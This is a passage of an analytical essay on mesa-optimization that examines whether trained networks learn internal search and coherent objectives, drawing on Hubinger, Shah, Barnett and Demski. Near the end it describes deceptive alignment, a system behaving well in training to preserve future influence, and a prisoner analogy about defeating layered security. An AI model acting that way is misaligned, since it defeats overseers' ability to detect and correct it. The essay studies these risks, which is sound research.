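Without a loop, lengthening the maze never makes the solver shorter than the memorized route, because each extra junction adds 1,800 bits to the solver and only one bit to the route. The solver is shorter only when there are more than about 1,800 mazes. The claim that compression can produce search from a single maze therefore depends on the network being able to reuse its weights over time, and without that reuse the argument needs diverse training data.

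Recent mathematics points to the same division between networks with and without loops. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) showed that the smallest weights correspond to the shortest program in transformers (the type of network behind language models) that apply the same block of layers repeatedly and whose weights must be multiples of a fixed step. The total size of the weights is measured by a norm, which developers commonly keep small with weight decay, shrinking every weight a little after each update. Musat proved that if K is the length of the shortest program for a function, the smallest norm of a network that computes it, raised to a suitable power and measured in those steps, approaches K/log₂K as K grows. For a million-bit program, this is about 50,000 weights of the smallest non-zero size.

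Networks without loops seem to favour small circuits rather than short programs. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, analysed residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. He showed that making a certain measure of their weights small is roughly equivalent to finding a small circuit that fits the data, though the guarantee allows a circuit as large as the square of the optimal size. The result applies only to functions that are hard to approximate, where halving the error takes more than four times as many gates.

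Jacot adds that the smallest circuit is a poor substitute for the shortest program when the solution's running time is much larger than its description length, as it is for a long search. For a network without loops, the relevant question may therefore be the one about minimal circuits, which is still open. A language model can still loop by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, and Musat notes that this makes transformers capable in principle of running any program.

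Neither result shows what training finds. Musat's theorem is about the best possible weights, not how training reaches them, and Jacot leaves a proof that gradient descent gets near the optimum to future work. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) reports a small experiment in which gradient descent missed a much shorter solution. One task was a simple artificial language in which every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. A reference network handled it with a 274-bit description. Networks trained by gradient descent scored almost as well but took 5,524 bits with no penalty on the weights and 5,610 with the L2 penalty, which is based on their squares. The network trained with the L2 penalty had a slightly smaller L2 norm than the reference network, 707.86 against 718.73, even though its description was much longer. Some of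 the extra length may come from writing out weights with many digits, so these figures don't prove that the trained networks used a more complicated method.

*Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) discusses a different kind of simplicity bias, a preference for low-degree functions, which are built from terms that each involve only a few inputs. Networks have trouble learning whether the number of 1s among many inputs is odd. A short program can compute this, but flipping any single input changes the answer, and no small group of inputs gives a clue to it. Similarly, *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) summarizes evidence that deep transformers typically learn interactions among few inputs before interactions among many.

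In the single-maze example, a bias towards low degree favours memorization. A memorized route gives the same output whatever the walls look like, so it has the lowest possible degree even if it is 2,000 turns long. The solver has a higher degree because its output depends on many walls jointly. A bias towards short programs would favour the solver, so the 2019 argument holds only if that bias is the stronger of the two.

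### Counting weight settings

Defenders of the compression argument can reply that training favours short programs even without a penalty on length. If an algorithm needs only some of a network's weights, the rest are free to vary, so many settings of the weights carry out the same algorithm. Training starts from a random setting and is more likely to reach an algorithm that many settings carry out than one that few do. If a solver fixes 2,000 bits of the weights and a memorized route fixes 5,000, the solver has 2^3000 times as many settings.

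The difficulty is the step from short programs to few fixed weights. Critics replied that the large regions may contain varied bundles of heuristics that all score about equally well. The calculation above also assumes that the network can run the solver without unrolling its loop. Musat studied random weights in very large looped networks and found no simple correspondence with short programs. If the expected number of non-zero weights grew without limit, networks with small norms became vanishingly rare. If it stayed finite, almost none of the networks produced any output. Musat calls these results partial and reports that earlier work on networks without loops was more favourable. One participant in the forum debate found the compression argument intuitive, but said they knew of no explicit evidence that a search with a simple objective takes less to specify inside a network than a bundle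 of heuristics does.

### Whether search has to mean enumeration

The other main reply is that the objection defines search too narrowly. The 2022 post defines it as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, and calls a process more search-like the more candidates it considers. Defenders of the argument mean a general procedure that takes a problem or goal and returns a plan, which can work from the top down. For example, someone planning a long drive might first choose the day and the main stops, then look up individual roads later, without listing complete routes.

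A general procedure can also produce its own heuristics. If a maze solver ignores the walls, the best route is a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line helps it choose which corridor to try first. The same heuristic works for any exit, so the network needs to store it only once. A planner that accepts any start and finish can also call itself on parts of a route, which is another reason for a short program to contain one general planner instead of many special ones. These techniques greatly reduce the computation that search requires, which weakens the objection that search wastes computation.

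The 2022 post's author accepted that people solve problems this way but would not call it very search-like, since people may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities. Another critic objected that the broader definition would cover every way of solving problems, even look-up tables. The reply was that it excludes methods that work only on a few problems. *Searching for Search*, a forum post about looking for search inside networks, concedes that "we don't even know what 'search' is" and that the range of possible search algorithms is much wider than the usual examples suggest.

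The definition of an optimizer affects what the compression argument can establish. A procedure that reasons from constraints to a plan may never score competing candidates, which would make it a general problem solver but not clearly an optimizer under the 2019 definition. But a planner that can accept many goals must represent the current goal somewhere in its activations, separately from the method for reaching it. This representation is closer to an explicit objective than anything in a bundle of heuristics, and researchers could try to find it and change it.

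## Which claims depended on scale, task diversity or architecture

The compression argument turned out to depend on whether a network can reuse its weights in a loop. Other parts of the 2019 prediction also had conditions. Hubinger and colleagues considered individual features of the task and the training process, and for most of them said whether they should make internal search more or less likely.

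| Feature | Condition attached | Predicted effect on internal search | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse tasks | Instances need distinct policies | More likely | "hypothesize"; a "toy model" that "suggests" it |
| Restricted tasks | Many narrow systems can compete with a general one | Less likely | "might be" a way to reduce it |
| Humans in the environment or the data | The task benefits from modelling people | More likely | "likely also capable"; "might be the case" |
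| Large model capacity | Training has an incentive to find search | More likely | "seem more likely" |
| Limited model size | Training selects for performance | Favours compressed policies, of which search is one | "will be driven to" |
| Memory between steps | Search needs more time than one step allows | More likely | "could make it easier"; "favors" |
| Hand-written search | It is relevant to the task | Less likely | "might decrease the benefit" |
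| Reachability | Training improves the network by small local steps | Less likely if a partial search doesn't help | "might fail to find" |
| Penalty on running time | None | Less likely | "hypothesize" |
| Smallest or shallowest circuit for a problem | None | Ruled out | "speculative conjecture" |
| A DQN agent that plays chess well | Reasonable limits on computation | Probably required | "arguably"; "plausibly" |
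| A table that learns each answer separately | None | Ruled out | "will never be" |

Only the claim about tables is unhedged, and it is close to true by definition, since a table that looks up a stored answer doesn't compare anything. Most of the others are comparative. They give the direction of a feature's effect but not its size, so the effects can't be added up. For example, if a recurrent network trains on varied tasks and has a hand-written tree search attached, the variety and the memory should make learned search more likely and the attached search should make it less likely, but the paper gives no way to tell which effect is larger.

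### Narrow tasks and tasks that involve people

Hubinger and colleagues had Eric Drexler's proposal for "comprehensive AI services" in mind when they suggested narrow training tasks as a precaution. In that proposal, many specialized systems together do what a single general system would do.

On AXRP, Filan proposed a version of this to Hubinger. If a developer cares about 50 environments, she could train 50 systems and deploy whichever one fits. Training would fix each system's task, so the system would need little computation at run time and might not have to search. Hubinger agreed that narrower training makes search less valuable, but he thought the world was so varied that even 10,000 tasks would each be general enough to need search. He was more hopeful about confining systems to subjects such as chemistry or protein folding, where there are no people to model, although he doubted that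 such systems could do everything developers would want.

In the toy model, Hubinger's reply amounts to the claim that restriction lowers N but leaves it above the point where search is advantageous. That could well be right for a system meant to run a company, but it is a guess about the size of N, which the paper left vague.

Hubinger and colleagues argued that a network that predicts people well may need some machinery for reasoning about optimization, because people often act as optimizers. They thought the network could probably use the same machinery to optimize for itself. A reader of the forum version objected that such a network would contain an optimizer without being one. For example, it might simulate a chess player to guess her next move, while a quite different process decides what to do with the guess. A co-author replied that the machinery would be learned and internal, so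 the network could use it for any purpose.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the passage conflates two ideas. A network could keep a model of human judgement as a source of information, or it could itself become a human-like reasoner, with human-like goals, because that is a good way to reproduce what human reasoners do. Only the second makes the whole network straightforwardly an optimizer. The participant thought the second idea might apply to tasks close to distinctly human activities, such as writing fiction or deciding criminal cases, but considered the argument speculative even by the paper's standards.

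### Whether training can get to a search

The arguments from generalization and compression concern which finished network would be better or simpler, while reachability concerns whether training can produce it. Because gradient descent works in small steps, Hubinger and colleagues argued that it could reach a search algorithm only if performance rose at least roughly the whole way there. They suspected that a significant part of the algorithm might have to be in place before it helped at all.

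The maze solver shows why this could be a serious obstacle. If a network has learned to predict which square each move leads to but can't score the squares, the predictions don't help it choose a move, so gradient descent tends not to preserve or improve them. By contrast, a heuristic can immediately use a rough sense of which squares are close to the exit. Search is therefore easier to learn if most of its parts are useful before the others exist. "Risks from Learned Optimization" doesn't say how often this is so, or how well training can get through a period when performance doesn't improve, though it calls the latter "likely to be critical".

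Model capacity affects reachability because a network can't learn an algorithm that it can't represent. The forum version used the term "algorithmic range", meaning how extensive a set of algorithms training can find. A reader said that machine learning researchers would call its examples inductive biases, and that range and capacity can differ. A big enough table has high capacity because it can represent any function, but it only ever runs one procedure. A co-author replied that they cared more about which general procedures a network could learn than about its number of layers, but that the two ideas were basically the same, and switched to "model capacity" to avoid confusing researchers.

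The revised paper's new term, "model capacity", was more familiar but arguably less accurate. The examples of architectures that should favour search are recurrent networks and neural Turing machines, which have a separate memory they can read and write. Both differ from ordinary networks in the kind of computation they can do, not in how many weights they have, so a reader could easily mistake the term for a claim about large networks.

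"Risks from Learned Optimization" also qualified its claim that a DQN agent good at chess would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. A reader pointed out that with unlimited space the agent could store the best move for every position, and the paper added a footnote assuming reasonable computational constraints. The reader also suggested that a very large bundle of heuristics might play well within realistic limits, but this led to no change in the text.

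### Memory and built-in search

A network that can save intermediate results and return to them can continue a search over many steps, while one that must finish its whole computation before each output has room for only a short search. Hubinger and colleagues therefore reasoned that memory reduces the implicit penalty on slow algorithms. Recurrent networks have this kind of memory within an episode (one run of a task). Hubinger and colleagues also imagined a network that kept information from one episode to the next, an architecture they called "completely hypothetical".

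A hand-written search should have the opposite effect, since it does work that the network would otherwise have had to learn. But Hubinger said on AXRP that a learned search could still develop inside one of the trained components if the hand-written one isn't the kind the problem needs. Building in search also doesn't determine what the system aims for if it learns its objective from data, for the same reason as in the maze with red doors.

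Systems built on language models now often have persistent memory and planning modules. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, cites surveys of deployed agents that have both, along with tools. By the 2019 paper's reasoning, persistent memory should make internal search more likely, and a planning module should make it less likely to the extent that the module does the searching. The paper's claims are about what training selects, so both effects depend on whether the network is trained with these additions or only receives them afterwards.

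### Four meanings of scale

The paper treats four kinds of scale very differently: the number of parameters (also called weights), the amount of computation used in training, the amount used for each decision, and the system's general capability. People often summarize the prediction as a claim that search will appear at scale, which doesn't distinguish between them.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" makes two arguments about parameter count that point in opposite directions, since a larger network can represent more kinds of search but a smaller one has to compress its policy. Suppose the task is to solve five of the 500-junction mazes from the compression example. The memorized routes take 2,500 bits, and a general solver that can loop takes 2,000. A network with room for 1,500 bits can hold neither. One with room for 2,200 can hold only the solver, so it has to search to solve all five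 mazes if those are the only two options. A network with room for 10,000 bits can hold either, so search is no longer necessary, and the outcome depends on how strongly training prefers the shorter program.

Hubinger and colleagues first claimed that large capacity makes a mesa-optimizer more likely if training has some incentive to find one. In their later discussion of alignment, they left out that condition and wrote only that large capacity "increases the likelihood of getting a mesa-optimizer". A reader of the forum version suspected the reverse for chess, where if a network did perform something like a tree search, a larger network with the same training would stop doing so.

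On AXRP, Hubinger gave a further reason to expect search in large networks. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a big untrained network contains many smaller sub-networks, some of which are already close to a good solution by chance, and training strengthens those. The number of sub-networks grows combinatorially with size, so a large enough network might contain something close to a search before training begins. This would also make search easier for training to reach, because training would not have to build it from nothing. Hubinger offered this as a possibility and said the inductive biases of networks were too poorly understood for him to say much more.

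Hubinger's position on training compute seems to have changed. In 2019 he and his co-authors thought that using far more compute to train a model than to run it usually produced "simply a network of highly-tuned heuristics". Surplus training also goes into heuristics in the toy model. When Filan summarized the claim in 2021 as one about the ratio of run-time to training computation, Hubinger didn't entirely agree. He thought that more computation at either stage would make search more likely.

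His reason was double descent, in which a network's error on new data typically falls, then rises as the network overfits, and can fall again if training continues after the network fits its training data perfectly. Hubinger explained that stopping at the first perfect fit keeps whichever network training found first, whereas further training selects the simplest network that fits. If search is simple, more training therefore favours it. So the generalization argument and the compression argument can lead to opposite conclusions about training compute. The 2021 answer relies on search being simple in the weights of a real network, and Hubinger said he had no strong results on that. He also noted that developers generally don't train that far past a perfect fit.

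The two accounts agree most closely about compute per decision. The 2019 paper predicts that a penalty on running time will discourage search and that memory will encourage it. On AXRP, Hubinger said that the more computation a network has at run time, the more likely it is to be a mesa-optimizer. He thought depth was particularly important because a network needs several layers to propose options and then refine them. A wide, shallow network may do as much arithmetic, but it does most of it in parallel, and he agreed with Filan that selecting for shallow networks would work against search. The relevant quantity is therefore closer to the number of sequential steps than to total computation.

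This condition has become more favourable to search since 2019. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) includes test-time scaling in an introductory course. Test-time scaling means using more computation on each answer to improve it. Much of that extra computation goes into written intermediate steps, though, so a system could search through possibilities in its text without doing so within a single pass through the network.

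General capability is the vaguest of the four meanings. "Risks from Learned Optimization" predicts mesa-optimization mainly in systems "more advanced than those that exist today". It gives no threshold, date or probability, and no reason to think that capability itself leads to search. A system might be more advanced because it has a more expressive network and more varied tasks, which the paper does connect with search, or because it has more and better heuristics.

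"Risks from Learned Optimization" said that producing a mesa-optimizer with the systems of 2019 would probably require an artificial setup designed for the purpose. In 2021, Hubinger still guessed that most networks were not mesa-optimizers, though he said he had "no idea" how common they were. He observed that networks in unfamiliar situations often performed badly instead of competently pursuing the wrong goal.

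### Training on prediction

The 2019 paper contains little about the kind of training that later produced language models, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its examples are mostly agents that learn from reward. In their discussion of training methods, Hubinger and colleagues say that reinforcement learning is not necessarily the only kind that could produce mesa-optimizers, but they name just one other, generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes imitations and another is trained to tell them from real examples.

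A commenter argued at the time that a system trained only to predict could also become a mesa-optimizer if its data were diverse enough, and wanted the paper to mention this because it was counterintuitive and researchers might overlook it. The paper does allow for the possibility in a footnote, which states that optimization "might in principle take place in any sufficiently expressive learned system", but it offers no argument about prediction specifically.

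"Risks from Learned Optimization" claims that where people generated the training data, modelling people might give a network a very good starting point for predicting that data. This is the paper's most relevant claim for language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing and so fit the description better than any game-playing agent does. A participant in the original discussion considered the claim especially speculative.

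The other conditions are mixed for a language model of that period. Its data were extremely varied, but the dispute over GPT-2 showed that this doesn't prove each text needs its own policy. The model also computed each prediction in a fixed number of layers, which limited how long a search could be.

On the AXRP podcast in 2021, Hubinger extended the argument to language models, which he thought could also benefit from search. A language model might rely on rules of grammar and knowledge of how people write, or it might come up with several possible continuations and evaluate them. He thought such search was probably less likely than in a reinforcement learning agent, which acts over many steps and can benefit from making a plan and carrying it out, but not "impossible or even unlikely".

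The comparison with a writer is weaker for single words than for longer passages. A language model's last layer scores every word (or word fragment) in its vocabulary at once, so the model can rank all the next-word candidates without generating and testing them one by one. Search would be more useful when the best next word depends on what comes later, as in a rhyming poem, where a writer may need to choose the end of a line before starting it.

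### From "might" to "likely"

Some later papers keep the claim conditional. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) calls mesa-optimization a "possibility" and treats it, along with several related mechanisms, mainly as a hypothesis that motivates measuring how well researchers can steer a model. Kapelko's *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It proposes a mathematical definition of agency that combines curiosity with control over the environment, and concludes that agency has a "high probability" of emerging spontaneously when developers train large modern models. That conclusion depends on Kapelko's definition, which a network could meet without running the kind of search that the 2019 definition requires.

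Pierucci and colleagues state the claim most flatly: "Three converging pressures render mesa-optimization likely in capable systems". The first is that limited resources favour compact optimization algorithms over look-up tables. The second is that varied environments favour algorithms that can adapt by searching, because storing the policy directly would take exponentially more parameters. The third is that tasks requiring planning or strategy inherently benefit from internal search.

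All three pressures resemble something in the 2019 paper, but Pierucci and colleagues omit its conditions. Search is easily better than a look-up table, but the serious alternative to search is a set of heuristics that generalize. The 2019 paper's toy model contains no exponential, and it assumes that each instance needs its own policy. The closest match to the third pressure is the paper's remark about chess, which is hedged with "arguably" and "plausibly". Pierucci and colleagues also leave out reachability, hand-written search and the penalty on running time, all of which count against search. Elsewhere they are more careful, writing that capable models "can" acquire internal goals that "might" diverge from what developers specified.

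"Risks from Learned Optimization" mostly claims that task diversity makes search more likely than it would otherwise be, not that networks trained on diverse tasks will search. The conditions it describes may now hold, since developers train large networks on very varied data and let them compute for a long time before answering. Even so, we can't conclude that these networks search, because we don't know how likely search was without those conditions, and some other factors make it less likely.

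The defender could also cite the sentence in which Hubinger and colleagues say they believe mesa-optimization "will occur mainly" in advanced systems. That sentence may only say where to expect mesa-optimization if it occurs at all. Read alone, it sounds like a forecast that mesa-optimization will occur, but the rest of the paper fits the conditional reading better. Hubinger and colleagues call the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers "very poorly understood". One of several possibilities in their conclusion is that mesa-optimizers are "very unlikely to occur in advanced ML systems", in which case the problem they describe would not be a concern.

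The 2019 text therefore supports the conditional reading. The unconditional reading is closer to what Hubinger said two years later on AXRP, where he felt "pretty confident that search is going to be a component of models". But he was unsure how far to expect a really coherent objective or optimization process, and called this a limitation of the paper's analysis. "Risks from Learned Optimization" had already said in a footnote that it assumed search would be enough to produce coherent objectives, and that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for them.

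## The rival view: competence without a separate search and objective

Rohin Shah commented to Hubinger and colleagues that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. He expected the best chess program for any given amount of computation to be a network with a small hand-written search on top, but he thought AlphaZero's network might already play well without its tree search.

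A co-author of the paper estimated that without the tree search, that network played at about the level of an International Master, which is very strong but not superhuman. The co-author suspected that the network already did some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program. Neither side offered evidence from inside the network, and its playing strength was compatible with both views.

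### A game without useful heuristics

Another commenter invented a game to try to refute Shah. It uses SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any string into 256 random-looking bits. Changing one letter scrambles the result, and nobody knows how to predict even one of the bits without doing the calculation. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string that starts out empty, and after each turn the string's hash replaces the string. Player 1 wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns.

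No rule of thumb can tell a player which letter to choose, because a winning string looks like any other until someone computes the hashes. As stated, though, the game is easy to memorize. It always starts from the same empty string, so a player has to choose in only 1,023 positions, and a table can store the best move for each. The commenter also suggested a version with one player and a random starting string, which would need a separate table for every start. In this version, a player who guesses wins half the time, while one who computes all eight possible endings before the last three turns finds a winning one in about 255 games out of 256.

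Shah agreed, and said he had meant his claim to cover "realistic" tasks, which he didn't yet know how to define. Later in the thread he was less sure that networks would fail even on the random version. He said a network could memorize it in the limit, and he wouldn't be surprised if one got some accuracy without memorizing. That seems doubtful unless the network learned to compute the hash, since a good hash function leaves no pattern to exploit.

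The game refutes the unrestricted claim, but it is weaker evidence about what training produces, because a network would have to learn SHA-256 before it could search, and a partly learned hash function would not help it choose a letter. This is an extreme case of the reachability problem. Gradient descent would probably find neither good heuristics nor a search.

Restricting the claim to realistic tasks has some meaning even if "realistic" is undefined, because ordinary tasks are full of regularities that a hash function is designed to remove. But without a definition, Shah can call any awkward case unrealistic. His critic proposed machine learning itself as a realistic task that seems hard to do without search. Shah answered that people and meta-learned systems (networks trained to adapt to new tasks) both learn reasonably well without search, depending on how loosely one uses the word "search".

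The critic then described watching a child play logic puzzles. She starts a new game with trial and error and a lot of backtracking, gradually comes to recognize solutions early, and returns to trial and error when the puzzles get harder. Shah agreed that simulating moves is search if one knows the rules, but said that one usually doesn't have a good model of the system and needs something else. They disagreed more about how much of the world resembles a logic puzzle than about the puzzles themselves.

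### "Two clean parts"

Shah's other claim is about the objective, and it would matter even if networks did search. He found it plausible that training would produce systems that have broad abilities, usable in fairly new domains, but don't consist of "two clean parts", a mesa-objective and a set of capabilities. Such a system would have no single obvious objective in an unfamiliar situation.

Shah used people as his example. Someone may want a family and later decide that a life of public service is more fulfilling, and most people never work out what their ultimate goal is. Shah suspected that the messier design was also more efficient, mainly because humans and animals seem to have it, but he wasn't sure. He thought such systems might be more or less dangerous than the paper's mesa-optimizers. They might be more dangerous, for instance, because their objectives could change.

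This looks inconsistent with what he told AI Impacts that August, when he put the chance of a mesa-optimizer at about 70% if AGI arrived soon and through current techniques. He probably was using the term more broadly than the 2019 paper did. When he made a similar argument in another discussion, he added that "search" and "mesa objective" are less natural terms for such a system, because people might be able to instruct it to do new tasks. His 70% is therefore weak evidence for mesa-optimizers as the 2019 paper defined them.

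### Humans, chests and keys

Matthew Barnett used these doubts to argue against the definition in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019). Shah strongly agreed with the post but pointed out that Barnett wrote it right after a conversation with him, so their views are not independent.

Barnett argued that people don't meet the definition, although they are supposed to be the standard example of mesa-optimizers. He said a person usually considers three or four alternatives at most, and heuristics have already done most of the selecting by the time those come to mind. He also saw little reason to think the brain compares them against an explicit objective function. Someone who lists possible actions in a spreadsheet and picks the cheapest would qualify, but most human activity consists of walking around, looking for food, talking and doing a job.

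One reader asked why an objective stored in the connections of some part of the brain shouldn't count as explicit. Barnett replied that "explicit" means easy to extract, and he predicted that extracting a consistent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult. This test is stricter than the paper's wording requires. People may well pass if it is enough that some part of the brain scores the options and the choice depends on the scores.

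In his example from machine learning, an agent earns reward by opening chests, each chest needs a key, and keys are scarce in training. Going to the nearest key is then a good way to earn reward, and a small feedforward network can learn to do it. The network moves towards a key if one is in sight and otherwise follows the wall. In a maze with many keys and few chests, the same network will go on collecting keys that it can't use. It doesn't compare routes, and its only selection is to take the highest-scoring action at the output, though an observer would naturally describe it as maximizing keys.

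Strictly, even that last step compares candidates by a score, though Barnett sensibly treats it as trivial.

Even without assuming search, Barnett still worries about what he calls malign generalization, a term he credits to Hjalmar Wijk. Developers train a system on one objective, and in deployment it does something else, so bad that they would have preferred it to fail completely. When asked for realistic cases without a mesa-optimizer, Barnett admitted that he hadn't argued the point adequately. He fell back on the argument that if people are dangerous but are not mesa-optimizers, danger doesn't require a mesa-optimizer. That argument depends on his claim that people are not mesa-optimizers, which is the more contestable half of the post.

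A commenter answered this argument with an example of three prisoners. Alice does everything, including eating and sleeping, for the sake of escaping. Carol reads, works and makes friends, and would leave only if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour gathering information and planning an escape. Bob is psychologically more like Carol, but the prison's architect has to treat him like Alice. Five layers of security that each work 90% of the time will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty, because her opportunities arise by chance, but Bob will arrange for all five to fail at once. On this view, the question for safety is whether explicit optimization explains an appreciable part of a system's behaviour, even if not most of it.

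Shah did not think the disagreement went very deep. He distinguished three levels of worry about a trained system:

- it generalizes in some arbitrary harmful way;
- it generalizes in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, with a goal other than the one in training;
- it contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function.

He wanted researchers to test their proposals against the middle case, and feared that readers of the 2019 paper were mostly worrying about the last case.

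### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), written in response to the paper, provides terms for describing systems that pursue something without searching. A selection process can produce many candidates, evaluate each one and output the best, as a training algorithm does with settings of the weights. A control process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses sensor readings to correct its course during flight because it can't try several flights and keep the one that hit.

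Anyone measuring the optimization power of a selection process can compare its output with a random element of a known list. A controller has no such list, so the measurement depends on what the observer thinks could have happened instead. The controller need not contain a utility function either, in which case an observer has to infer one. Demski described a series of examples, from a bottle cap to a chess program:

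| System | Responds to what it senses | Explicit target | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually | No |
| Plant | Yes | None apparent | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The missile is the most awkward case for the 2019 definition. It may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by formulas. It then has an objective and works out how to achieve it, but it doesn't count as an optimizer because it doesn't compare plans. The chess program counts because it uses selection to control. Demski called this the best known way to build a powerful controller, but thought that systems become "agent-like" somewhere before that stage. He was still somewhat confused about the distinction between selection and control, and said it might separate two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds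 of object.

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski applied the distinction to trained networks. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner, to achieve an objective. A mesa-controller is any network with an effective strategy for steering towards an objective, so the term covers mesa-searchers as well as networks that work like thermostats or have memorized useful interventions.

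He preferred the broader category because he saw no natural place to draw a line. Methods range gradually from brute-force search to search guided by heuristics, then to methods such as Newton's, which exploit a problem's structure but still iterate, and then to direct solutions by calculus, decision trees, and finally look-up tables. He argued that two networks at different points on this scale are equally concerning if they are equally effective at the same harmful thing.

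The broader category may exclude almost nothing. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that it covered any highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding systems that are completely myopic, such as one that answers each question well with no regard to later consequences, but he wasn't sure how to define "completely myopic". The 2019 definition is at least specific enough that a given network could fail to meet it.

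### A policy that contains an optimizer

The discussion of human modelling had already raised the possibility that a network could contain an optimizer without being one. Shah later developed this idea by contrasting two designs, while debating a proposal to find a network's search procedure and point it at a goal that developers choose. In the first design, the whole system is a search. It looks for a plan that achieves its single goal and carries out the first step. In the second, the system has a search subroutine, and another part of the network chooses a problem, passes it to the subroutine and uses the answer.

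Shah didn't count a system that uses search as a subroutine as a mesa-optimizer, and asked what its mesa-objective would be. Each call to the search has a target, but the target changes from call to call. The process that sets the targets may itself be a collection of heuristics, and replacing one target would not replace that process.

The proposal's author had roughly this design in mind and thought people have it too. He gave the example of a colleague who, over a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, settle complaints from neighbours and get books shipped abroad by Christmas. Someone who can do all that has a general planner that accepts new goals. He conceded that most people seldom use theirs and mostly act on stored habits. He expected that fixing a person's planner on one goal would produce something quite different from a human. That expectation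 somewhat supports Shah's point that a person's goals don't come from the planner.

### What the authors conceded

Hubinger and colleagues had allowed for much of this in a footnote. They wrote that their ultimate worry was optimization "in the direction of some coherent but unsafe objective", and they assumed that search is enough for coherent objectives. They called this assumption reasonable but said it was unclear "both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient".

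Demski's missile has a coherent objective but probably doesn't search, so search doesn't seem necessary for having one. Search doesn't seem sufficient either, because the network with a search subroutine may have no coherent objective overall. Neither case has been observed in a trained network, but they show that the assumed link between search and a coherent objective needs evidence beyond evidence that a network searches.

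The authors still had reasons to start from search. On AXRP, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has goals if treating it as having them is a good way to predict its behaviour. A definition based on mechanism avoids inferring goals from behaviour. A commenter on *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* said the authors also needed to assume something about a network's internals before they could argue that training favours one kind of network over another. The arguments from generalization and compression would be hard to state about "goal-directed systems" in general.

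One of the paper's authors, replying to Barnett, was willing to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that agents' own goals, however agents are best described, generally differ from the reward used in training. People are not a counterexample to that second claim. The author also thought that talking only about malign generalization would be too limiting, and expected solutions to come from a specific view of how agents work internally, though not necessarily the view that they are optimizers. Another participant in the discussion still thought that all the models he worried about most do some search, at least to the extent that people do, but said he was "definitely uncertain".

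### Models that reason at length

Shah later doubted that the systems people care about would contain a search with a replaceable goal. He considered this a very specific claim about how intelligence works, so he gave it a low probability to begin with, and he found the arguments for it weak. He also thought heuristics would be more computationally efficient than search. A model limited to 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but most of the work would be in proposing them.

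Measuring optimization power in bits illustrates his point. Singling out one plan from 10^100 takes about 332 bits. Choosing the best of a million proposals supplies about 20, so whatever generated the proposals must supply the other 312. A participant in the debate accepted that the generator supplies most of the optimization but replied that selection is still useful. If the quality of proposals follows a bell curve and the system judges them perfectly, the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations better than average.

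OpenAI then released its o-series, models that produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. A critic called Shah's remark about efficiency "quite ironic in retrospect", because machine learning researchers were now excited about spending enormous sums on computation at run time. The critic took this to mean that much capability would come from generating possibilities and discarding the bad ones, the kind of search Shah had called inefficient.

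Shah stood by the remark. He said he had expected for years that early powerful systems would be expensive to run, and had criticized analyses that assumed otherwise. He saw "a world of difference" between getting better results by thinking longer and having an explicitly represented goal that someone could swap for another. He seriously doubted that the first transformative systems would have such a goal, and was uncertain about later superintelligent ones.

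He seems right about what the o-series shows. Its success undermines any argument that developers won't pay for computation at run time, but a better set of heuristics can also use more time, and whether written-out reasoning counts as internal search is a separate question. The critic's account is also hard to reconcile with a mesa-objective, because it says the target of the search comes from the prompt or a separate evaluator, and developers can change either. Shah agreed that near-future systems would be easy to redirect in this way, as chatbots already were. If that remained true up to superintelligence, he would conclude that the alignment problem had not arisen by default.

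### Reading a goal out of the weights

The disagreement matters to anyone who hopes to inspect a network for bad goals. If the objective is a distinct component, researchers can try to find it, read it and perhaps replace it. This was part of the appeal of search for its defenders, who hoped to divide models into separate pieces. Barnett warned that a technique for discovering a network's objective becomes very difficult to use if the network has no explicit one. Shah's critic in the 2019 exchange suggested training networks to have two cleanly separated parts if that turned out to be safer, but this would help only if researchers could tell whether the training had worked.

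A network may contain a readable goal that isn't a scoring function. Ngo, in *On Goal-Models* (2026), proposes replacing utility functions with goal-models, which are like world-models except that they represent how an agent wants the world to be. He calls the idea "fairly inchoate". If the idea is right, a network's goal could be as detailed and spread out as its knowledge, and finding one number that rises with success would recover only a small part of the goal.

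Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine attempts to infer goals from behaviour and attempts to find them in a model's internal states. They identify technical and conceptual problems with both and conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". This is a much broader claim than Barnett's objection to one definition. It would also be a problem for Shah's middle level of worry, which depends on deciding when a system has a goal.

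### Deception without a searcher

The paper's argument that deceptive alignment could arise depends on the mesa-objective. In *Deceptive Alignment*, the forum version of that part of the paper, the system behaves well in training because outcomes that reduce its future influence are likely to rank low in its mesa-objective. A network without a mesa-objective has no such ranking, so the argument as written doesn't apply to it.

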